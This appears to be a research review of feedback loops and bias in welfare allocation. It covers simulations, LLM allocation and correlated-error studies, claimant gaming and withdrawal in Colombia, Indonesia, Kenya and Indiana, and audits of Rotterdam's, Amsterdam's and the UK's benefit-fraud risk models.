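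His model uses an urn of coloured balls, as the model of police patrols did, but each person has their own urn. Everyone starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which gives a 50% chance of a "high risk" label. Each label then adds k balls of the matching colour. If k is 0.1, one "high risk" label raises the chance of another from 50% to 52%, and most people stay fairly close to 50% for life. If k is 10, one label raises it to 92%, and in the long run about four in five people end up below 10% or above 90%, though everyone started out identical.

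Laufer claims that a tool can pass validity tests and still create such differences, but he doesn't run a validity test on the simulated people. His model suggests that a test at any single moment would find the predictions perfectly calibrated, even though the assessments themselves had produced every difference between people. A person's share of blue balls is her chance of getting the "high risk" label next time, so among people with a predicted chance of 90%, 90% will get it.

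This applies to benefits wherever an agency reviews claimants every year and uses its own past findings as evidence. The effect can be trivial or severe depending on k, and Laufer chose his values for illustration. His urn model also keeps all past results, while some real tools drop old ones. He mentions a US pre-trial tool that considers failures to appear in court over the past two years. An agency that let its flags expire would weaken the loop in the same way.

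### A screening model that put more children in care

Du, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System*, modelled a chain of decisions. After someone reports a concern about a child, a screener decides whether to pass the report on, a caseworker decides whether the concern is justified, and a judge decides whether to remove the child from home. In federal records from 2000 to 2017, stays in care fell into two groups, short and long. Among children who entered at age ten, the typical short stay was 10 days for White children and 9 days for Black children, and the typical long stay was 680 days for White children and 804 days for Black children.

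The simulation's monthly forecasts for 2018 had a correlation of 0.98 with the real numbers. Du and colleagues then replaced the human screeners with a model based on one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose developers meant it to assist screeners. The number of children in care rose in every version they tried, although a 2018 federal law pays states to keep children out of care. The increase was largest when the model could easily tell children headed for long stays from the rest.

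The simulation's rates help explain why. Du and colleagues assume that screeners pass on 70% of children headed for long stays and that caseworkers find the concern justified in 70% of those cases, so 49 of every 100 such children enter care. A model that recognised all 100 would pass them all on, and 70 would enter care. The model would screen better than the screeners did, but the system as a whole would move further from the law's aim. This comes close to an emergent harm, and it requires only one scoring model and an unchanged workforce.

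The effect on racial gaps depended on the assumptions. The gap between Black and White children grew among long stays when long-stay and short-stay children had clearly different profiles, and among short stays when their profiles were similar. If people also reported Black families more readily without good reason, more children entered care and the gaps widened.

The 70% rates are assumptions, because the federal data include only children who entered care. The most important assumption is that caseworkers find the same share of cases justified no matter how many they receive. A caseworker who gets 100 files instead of 70 might dismiss more of the weak ones, which would shrink the increase. Similarly, when a scoring model sends a benefits office twice as many claims to check, the office can use its records of checks and refusals to see whether it still refuses the same share.

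### Language models that hand out paid work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 large language models as allocators. They told each model to act as the mayor of a small town and assign a series of tasks to a team of 12 smaller language models. The tasks were mathematics problems and multi-step factual questions. The team member given a task earned a commission whether or not its answer was right, and the others earned nothing.

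There are 63 sequences of 50 tasks. Shi and colleagues grouped tasks on which the same members tend to do well, so the allocator faces a lasting choice between using the strongest members and sharing the work. After each assignment, it receives the members' records, the return on investment so far and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, here in the number of tasks each member has received. It is 0 if everyone has had the same number and approaches 1 if one member has had them all. The return is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost, and the final score is

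(1 − Gini) × return on investment.

Shi and colleagues also ran simple rules on the same tasks. The table shows three of these rules alongside the best and worst language models. The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns, presumably because they are averages over many sequences.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
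| Rule: choose among the members with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and the equal-shares rule and the highest-returns rule both beat all 20. General ability was a poor predictor of a model's score, since some of the models that people rated highest in open conversation came near the bottom.

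Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they favour total output over equal shares, but the returns don't fit this well. The highest-returns rule earned a return of about 122, while the best model earned 69. The models gave out tasks unequally, but not to the members who produced the most for their cost.

The members' starting profiles may be part of the reason. The instructions include a table of each member's results on general ability tests. For xAI's Grok 4, the number of tasks a member received had a correlation of 0.88 with its starting profile and only 0.26 with the return it actually earned. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. Grok 4's pattern resembles the concern in the welfare scenario that an allocator will go by the label a person arrives with instead of her later record. But the evidence is only a correlation,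 because Shi and colleagues did not change the labels at random. The instructions also say that the models will get information about each member's cost, but the table lists only ability. Cost makes up half of the return, so the models started with incomplete information.

Small changes to the instructions altered who got the work. When Shi and colleagues limited nine models to very short written reasoning, inequality rose in eight, but returns rose in only five. In another test, they promised ten models rewards for equal shares or threatened penalties for unequal ones. Each approach raised the equality measure by 0.08 on average and lowered returns by six or seven points. Appeals to fairness as a value had less than half that effect. An agency could therefore change who gets help by editing an AI agent's instructions, without changing a rule or telling anyone.

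The "welfare" in this benchmark is access to paid tasks. The 12 recipients have no needs, income or legal entitlement, and the fairness measure counts only how evenly the tasks are spread. A benefits agency should pay only people who qualify. If three people in 12 qualified and the agency paid only those three, in equal amounts, it would score 0.25 for equality, as low as the highest-returns rule. A ministry therefore can't use this ranking to choose a model for deciding claims. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and the order may be quite different for their successors. The comparison with simple rules is more useful, because an agency could run it on its own past claims before replacing a rule with an AI agent.

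### Different models with the same wrong answers

If three agencies bought language models from three companies, the models' mistakes might be close to independent, and few people would then be excluded by all three agencies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how different such models are, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

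On the first leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On the second leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That estimate rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but by only two points if they come from the same company. On the first leaderboard, a shared company or underlying design mattered more than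 accuracy. An agency that bought the best model from each of several suppliers could still get much the same mistakes from all of them.

Some of this agreement has an innocent explanation, since a question may have one wrong answer that would tempt any reader. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and that in some cases they agreed because the test itself was flawed. Similarly, three systems in a benefits office might all disagree with a caseworker's decision because the caseworker made a mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting answers by comparing each pair's agreement on wrong answers with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question.

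That newer study also measures shared errors differently, dividing the shared wrong answers by all the cases in which at least one model was wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 questions in 100. They are both wrong on 4 of these and give the same wrong answer to 3. The measure used by Kim and colleagues gives 3 in 4, or 75%, while the newer one gives 3 in 16, or 19%. The second figure is more relevant to a refused claimant because it is nearer to the chance that another office will make the same mistake.

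Neither figure transfers directly to a decision with only two outcomes. If two offices both wrongly refuse the cleaner, they have given the same wrong answer, so the first measure would always be 100%. The relevant measure for such decisions is how often both offices are wrong about the same person.

Kim and colleagues came closer to such a decision by having 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. With 20 different models, about 20% would get none. Using different models therefore removed most of the overlap but left far more applicants without an interview than independent decisions would.

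Some of those exclusions were justified, because the CVs suited the job badly and every firm was right to reject them. When each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could take only one, successful applicants got jobs they ranked higher if all the firms shared a single model, because the few applicants it favoured could choose among several offers. That gain has little relevance to entitlements, because a childcare place doesn't make up for a lost rent allowance.

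In the job simulation, when firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. If welfare programmes used different models, an AI agent that applied to every programme for a claimant would thus help her more than if they shared one, and claimants without such an agent would fall further behind.

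Kim and colleagues also tested language models as judges of other models' answers. A judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. If an agency had a second AI agent review the first one's refusals, the reviewer would likewise catch mistakes that only the first agent makes but approve those they share.

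### Agents that settle on a habit together

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let copies of one language model interact, which the tests above did not do. In each round, two of 24 agents were paired at random and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

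Each group came to use a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others.

In a test with two letters, Q and M, an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Yet groups of these agents settled on M much more often than on Q. Ashery and colleagues traced the difference to what the agents did after failing to match. After failing with M and then Q, an agent returned to M in 85% of trials, but after failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q in only 45%. A neutral agent would return to its first letter equally often in both cases. This bias gave M an early lead, which each successful match then reinforced.

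Testing each agent with an empty memory before deployment would have found no bias, and in this sense the group's preference is emergent. But Ashery and colleagues found its source by giving a single agent different histories. Agencies that test an AI agent only with an empty memory would miss biases that appear once it has a record of past dealings, and could catch some of these by also testing it with such records.

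Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In the welfare scenario, one department whose system never revises its verdicts might convert all the others or have almost no influence. Replacing the model could change which happens, even if every agency kept its rules.

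These agents could base their choices only on one another's choices, and they earned points only for matching. An agency's agent has a claimant's file and a statute to apply. It has a reason to match other agencies only if managers judge it on consistency, as Darius and colleagues expect them to. The experiments also used identical agents that met at random, while real agencies would have different systems and fixed channels of communication. Ashery and colleagues list more realistic networks, mixtures of models, and conventions about gender or race as future work.

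None of these studies gave an AI agent a claimant's file with another agency's flag attached, the step the welfare scenario depends on. Researchers could show an agent the files of entitled claimants with no flag, with an unexplained "high risk" flag, or with a flag that states its source and error rate. If the unexplained flag raised wrongful refusals from 10% to 15%, about 700 files in each version would usually be enough to detect the increase. Since the models in the letter experiments behaved so differently from one another, researchers would have to repeat the test whenever an agency changed its model.

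## Field evidence on how claimants respond to allocation rules

Laboratory tests can show how a model treats a claimant, but the feedback loops in the welfare scenario also depend on how claimants react. Claimants game a rule when they change what they do or report to get a better decision, as the cleaner would if she left a second job off her form. They withdraw when they give up a claim or never make one, as she would if she stopped sending in payslips because the office had lost the last three.

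In an agency's data, withdrawal makes need look smaller, as in the budget loop, while gaming makes it look greater by adding people to the records or making the people already there look poorer. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 people entitled to a benefit claim it. If 500 of these claimants give up, and 500 people who aren't entitled adjust their answers and get in, the agency still pays 7,000 people, and neither change shows up in its total.

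Most of the programmes that researchers have studied used simple formulas, such as the proxy-means test, a short, fixed scoring model that estimates a household's poverty from its housing, possessions and schooling. None of the programmes described here involved an AI agent. The studies are therefore a better guide to who responds to a score, and under what conditions, than to how large the response to an AI system would be.

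### Colombia, after officials learned the formula

In the early 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using interviews about their housing, utilities, schooling and income. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003.

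Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 the records contained many more people scoring at or just below 47 than just above it, a pattern economists call bunching, and the gap widened over the following years. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, and found no break at 47.

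They also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so whoever lowered the scores had usually altered the answers instead of typing in a new total. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

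The 45,000 files also named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk, which points to officials rather than claimants. Officials had a motive, because benefits could win votes. The gap at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before the next election. Before they knew the formula, some politicians had instead held more interviews around election time, while many residents still thought that an interview was enough to qualify.

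By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover leave open whether all of this manipulation did harm, because some of the people whose scores officials lowered may have been poor in ways the formula missed, and the falsified records can't be used to check.

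A scoring model fitted to Colombia's data would learn from 45,000 copies of one fabricated record. After 2002, agencies used the same score to allocate housing improvements, food for the elderly and educational subsidies as well as health insurance. One false score could therefore qualify a household for several programmes, while an honest family scoring 48 could lose access to all of them. The agencies' decisions were correlated in this way long before anyone proposed connecting AI agents.

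### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Every three or four years, Indonesian interviewers visit about 25 million households to collect data for a proxy-means test. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, worked with the government to randomly vary the 2015 questionnaire across the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers asked households about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and about either mobile-phone SIM cards or modern toilets. A family that thought a television would count against it next time had a reason not to buy one, or to hide the one it had.

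About six months later, in a national household survey, families in the provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a television. Only 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a drop of about 15%. A year later the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect.

Retailers' sales figures showed no matching fall. Sales in those provinces would have had to drop by 61% to account for the survey answers, and Banerjee and colleagues could rule out a drop of more than about 4%. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from misreporting. The researchers calculated that denying ownership of a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easier to hide than the number of rooms, which an interviewer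 can count by walking through the house.

The "lack of distortion" in the title refers to what people bought, but what they reported matters just as much for a feedback loop. Families understated their possessions in a survey that had no role in choosing beneficiaries, and the agencies that do choose them can't see who gave which answers. But the government uses that survey to measure poverty, so a question in the targeting census had biased the kind of independent check that could expose withdrawal. The bias was small and short-lived, and it affected how rich or poor households looked through only one possession among many, but it would be hard to detect without an experiment.

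### Who knew the formula, who gained and who entered the answers

Colombia and Indonesia both scored households on their possessions and living conditions. Colombia's records became badly corrupted, while in Indonesia's experiment what people reported changed only temporarily. The difference probably comes from how each country divided the work.

| | Colombia from 1998 | Indonesia in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
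| Who knew the formula | Municipal officials | A few staff in Jakarta |
| Who gained from a lower score | Families, and local politicians seeking votes | Families |
| Who collected the answers | Municipalities | The national statistics agency |
| What changed | The recorded answers of about three million people | Reported television ownership in a later survey |

In Colombia, the local officials who knew which answers would lower a family's poverty score to the eligibility cutoff of 47 also controlled the files and faced an election. Indonesian households could guess that owning a television affected their eligibility, but not by how much, and the interviewers had no obvious stake in the result.

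The two countries differ in many other ways, and Banerjee and colleagues did not look for tampering by officials. The timing within Colombia is stronger evidence, because the break at 47 appeared in the same system soon after the formula's release. But over the same years, residents were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, so demand for low scores was probably rising too.

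Households can also manipulate their scores without help from officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found sizable bunching at a benefit threshold in a nationwide welfare programme in the country of Georgia, and studied how households did this themselves.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and formula in 2003 and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but it also prevents honest claimants from checking their own scores. The secrecy may not last if many officials need the formula for their work.

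### A published rule that allows for gaming

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested whether an institution could publish its rule and still get usable scores. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. Lenders in Kenya already use such data to decide on small loans.

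In some weeks, the app offered no reward for changing phone use, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, it paid for one particular behaviour, such as three shillings for each text sent, which showed how easily people could change it. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if an algorithm predicted from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" one, and either showed them the formula or kept it secret.

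The robust rule comes from a model of how people will respond. The model assumes that the effort of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If the rule pays β cents for each extra call or text, and α measures how costly that behaviour is to change, a typical person changes it by

β / α.

The standard rule for spotting high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. Texts were easy to change (α = 0.035), so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. Calls were harder to change (α = 0.591), so it predicts only about one extra call. The robust method chooses the weights that minimize error after people make these changes. It cut the weight on texts to 0.107 cents and kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542 cents.

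The results below combine three targets: income, intelligence and general phone activity. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between the payment a person received and the payment they would have received if the guess had been perfect.

| Rule | Error with a secret formula | Error with a published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret standard rule to a published robust one would raise an institution's error by only about 8%. This suggests that the loss from disclosure can be modest if developers plan for it, although firms often argue that disclosure would ruin their models.

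The experiment is weaker evidence about benefits than these figures suggest. Each figure for an actual test rests on 216 to 252 person-weeks. In the income test, participants who saw the formula tended to change their calls and texts in the direction it rewarded, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out no change. Phone use also hardly predicted income to begin with. The standard set of phone measures explained about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payout of just over three dollars. For an agency using such a score, its inaccuracy would be a bigger problem than gaming. The participants were also trying to look rich, for small sums, whereas a family whose rent depends on a score has far more reason to change its behaviour.

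Still, two findings matter for agencies that plan to use AI. First, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to game the rule as people at the 10th, so a naive published rule rewards skill at gaming as well as need. Second, the robust rule depends on measurements of how hard it is for people to change their details, so an agency would have to repeat the measurements if claimants' AI agents made this easier.

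Because the method favours traits that people find hard to change, it could also lead a benefits office to rely on traits such as district and household size, which can act as proxies for ethnicity.

### Indiana's claimants who dropped out

In December 2006 the US state of Indiana hired IBM to process applications and renewals for food assistance (SNAP), cash support for poor families with children (TANF) and health cover for people on low incomes (Medicaid). Local caseworkers had previously guided families through the process, but under the new system claimants applied online or through call centres and spoke to a different person each time. Call-centre staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and one missing document could be enough for a denial. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had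 gone missing.

The state introduced the system in 59 of its 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008, then halted the expansion because of poor performance and ended the contract in December 2009. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares these counties with the others, leaving out the two most populous, which never switched. It uses records of nearly three million recipients, linked to tax data. Food-assistance enrolment in the two groups of counties had risen and fallen together for years before the change.

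A year after the switch, enrolment in the automated counties was 15% lower for SNAP, 24% lower for TANF and 4% lower for Medicaid than in the comparison counties. Renewal rules seem to explain much of the difference between programmes. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year. Among people who were receiving all three benefits before the switch, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over the next three years, SNAP enrolment by 4.2% and Medicaid enrolment hardly at all. This gap can't be due to differences in who claimed each benefit, because the same people were claiming all three.

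Continuous monitoring by an AI agent could spare claimants these renewals, but an error in the data could then stop a payment on any day.

People who dropped out at renewal were needier than those deterred from applying. After the switch, people leaving SNAP in the automated counties had average past incomes 7.9% lower than the comparison would predict, and a disability rate 5.1% higher. The people deterred from applying were mainly better off, so new recipients had average past incomes 8.9% lower. Overall, the remaining recipients were slightly poorer on average. Officials who judged the system by recipients' average need would have concluded that targeting had improved, even though needier people were dropping out at renewal.

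Enrolment figures alone don't separate people who gave up from people the system wrongly refused or people who were no longer entitled, so Indiana's figures give, at best, an upper limit for withdrawal. The welfare scenario depends on people staying away because they fear further scrutiny. Wu and Meyer did not test that, and Indiana's claimants faced lost papers and unanswered calls, not risk flags. The feedback loop through the budget did not close either, because the state noticed the failures and abandoned the system. But four years after the system ended, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere, while TANF enrolment had recovered.

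One contractor's faults hit three benefits at once, and 88% of TANF recipients in the affected counties received all three. This is an example of a shared system failing the same families across programmes, although Wu and Meyer do not report how many families lost all three benefits.

Agencies can notice gaming more easily than withdrawal. In Colombia, gaming left a cluster of scores at the cut-off and thousands of identical files. People who give up leave no similar trace, and Wu and Meyer could measure withdrawal because 33 counties had kept the old system and could be used for comparison. An agency that looks only at its own records will therefore tend to find cheating and overlook the people it has driven away. If it responds with stricter checks, it may drive away more. Indiana's officials had wanted automation partly to reduce fraud.

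### Scores that go out of date

A score can also become wrong because people's lives change, even if nobody games it or withdraws. Colombia generally interviewed each household only once in its 1994–2003 census, so a family could keep the same score for years. The country's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999. The designers meant the score to reflect long-term living conditions, not temporary losses of income, but a family that permanently lost its livelihood would also have kept its old score until someone interviewed it again. Indonesia's government collected answers in mid-2015 and first used the resulting list of beneficiaries in early 2017, when the data were about a year and a half old.

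None of these four studies measured how quickly scores lose accuracy, but an invented example shows how errors can build up. Suppose a country has 10,000 households, of which 3,000 are poor, and a formula identifies all of them correctly on the day of the interview. Each year, 10% of poor households escape poverty and 300 others fall into it. After one year, the programme wrongly refuses 300 poor households and wrongly pays 300 that are no longer poor. After four years, it wrongly refuses about 970, nearly a third of poor households. It still pays 3,000 households, so the errors don't show up in its budget or caseload.

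Such errors exclude people who became poor recently, like the cleaner after she lost half her hours. They also favour families who have recovered, and those families have no reason to report it.

The formula can also become outdated. Owning a flat-screen television was a sign that a household in Indonesia was well off when only one in nine had one, but it would be a much weaker sign of income if most households did. Part of Colombia's formula depended on the minimum wage, and a clerk had to enter the current figure in the software. Camacho and Conover found discrepancies in this part of the score in 720 municipalities. Clerks entering the wrong minimum wage, by accident or on purpose, could explain them.

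Refitting the formula on a new survey corrects for changes in what owning a television or earning a wage indicates about a household's poverty, but it doesn't update a family's answers from six years ago. Refitting can also fail if people keep gaming each new version, as it sometimes did in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues. To keep answers current, an agency has to ask claimants for them more often, and in Indiana the programme with the most frequent renewals lost the largest share of its claimants.

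## Audits of risk scoring in benefit agencies

The scoring models that European agencies use to pick claims for investigation are harder to explain than Colombia's poverty formula, which the government could explain to local officials in a pamphlet. Claimants seldom learn that a model picked them. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from audits, in which journalists, public auditors or the agencies' own analysts examine a model's inputs, training data or results.

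Investigators record errors only in the claims they investigate, so an auditor needs to know whether a model was trained on past investigations and whether a random sample of claims is available for comparison. Finding out whether a mistake spreads or persists also requires checking whether the same people were flagged by other agencies or in later years.

### Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients

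From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a scoring model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked recipients. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others got home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

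*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analyzed Rotterdam's risk-scoring model. The city handed over the model but not its training data. Instead, it sent charts of each variable in a web file, and the file's source code turned out to contain the actual records, without names. The journalists could therefore run the model on about 12,700 real people.

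To isolate one trait, the journalists scored everyone in the file twice, for example once as a man and once as a woman, and kept the other inputs the same. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the riskiest tenth. People were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score when they were recorded as speaking poor Dutch instead of good Dutch. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be selected.

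The training data came from past investigations, and about half of the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of Rotterdam's recipients. Some of the investigations had started with anonymous tips, and others with sweeps of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city retrained the model every year and added the results of investigations that the model itself had triggered, which created a feedback loop. Braun and colleagues examined only the version used in 2020 and 2021, so they could not measure how much the loop had changed the scores.

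People under 27 made up 7% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data. The data included 52 of them, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and being young raised it.

Higher scores for a group don't prove that a model is wrong about the group. The journalists had no record of who in the file had broken a rule, so they couldn't tell whether women or people with poor Dutch did so more often. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. If 21% of people picked at random had broken a rule, about a third of the people the model picked would have, and the other two-thirds would be investigated despite having done nothing wrong.

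Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021, and had concluded that language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The model's code contained a script to test whether groups such as women were over-represented, but the city confirmed that staff had not used it. According to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors objected in 2021 that residents could not find out whether the model had flagged them.

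### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. The city immediately gave its code and documents to journalists at Lighthouse Reports. It also ran tests the journalists designed, using data it could not legally release. Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

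The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to treat vulnerable groups fairly and to outperform its caseworkers. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, but not gender or ethnic background. Its developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

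Past investigations again supplied the training data. Investigators had marked more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy", while the city's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

It also had to decide what counted as fair. The figures for its first model show how much depended on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
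|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistaken flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model's results were less favorable to non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were mistaken, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. When this share differs between groups, no adjustment can make an imperfect model's results equal for them on every measure.

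Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is also easier to calculate, because an agency only has to investigate the people the model flags. To calculate the share wrongly flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate, the agency would also need to know the truth about everyone else.

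The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western nationality. The caseworkers whom the model was supposed to improve on had different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and appeared slightly more lenient toward applicants of non-Dutch nationality.

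To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the file held 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators had marked 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers would count each marked Western case as 1.25 cases and each marked non-Western case as 0.83, and swap these weights for the unmarked cases. Both groups would then have a rate of 50 in 100, so inferring an applicant's nationality from her other details would no longer improve the model's predictions in training.

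The developers' correction for nationality largely worked. In the city's tests, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of mistaken flags. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and other applicants, which already disadvantaged parents, widened.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on every incoming application, now with real investigations. The bias reversed: the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

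The extra investigations probably occurred because cases worth investigating were more common in the training data than among new applicants. They made up about half of the training cases. Suppose they made up 20% of new applications, and that cases worth investigating and those not worth investigating each resembled their counterparts in the training data. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 24% chance that a case was worth investigating, and the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.84 for that chance to be 56%. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the cut-off was too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

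The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. Distribution shift is one possible explanation, because the developers had chosen weights that cancelled an imbalance in one file of old investigations, and the same weights could overcorrect among applicants with a different mix of circumstances. But the pilot lasted only three months, so some of the gaps may be noise. If the model had scored 500 men and 500 women and wrongly flagged 50 men and 61 women, the gap would be 22%, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

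During Amsterdam's pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could tell whether caseworkers would have shown the same bias with the pilot's applicants. Leaving a random tenth of applications to the caseworkers would have given at least a rough answer. The earlier figures are also somewhat uncertain, because Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its results when it re-ran parts of its analysis for journalists.

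Even so, Amsterdam checked for bias more thoroughly than most agencies. Lighthouse Reports says it has found evidence of discrimination in welfare fraud models in five European countries, and that CNAF, the French family benefits fund, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. CNAF's answer doesn't show that its model is biased, what data the developers used, or whether they had a random sample. Sweden, where the Social Insurance Agency administers benefits, is also on Darius and colleagues' list of problem cases, but its inclusion is a judgement, not a measurement of whom the agency's algorithm over-selects.

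### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions offers advances to people who can't wait for their first regular Universal Credit payment. Since May 2022, it has used a scoring model to flag requests for advances that might be fraudulent, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The department withholds payment on flagged requests until a caseworker has reviewed them.

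According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, DWP trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. It also feeds the outcomes of reviews back into the model, which could start the same loop as in Rotterdam. To guard against this, DWP mixes a randomly chosen control group in with the high-risk requests. It also doesn't tell caseworkers which requests came from the model or what score they got, so they can't read a claim more strictly because of its score.

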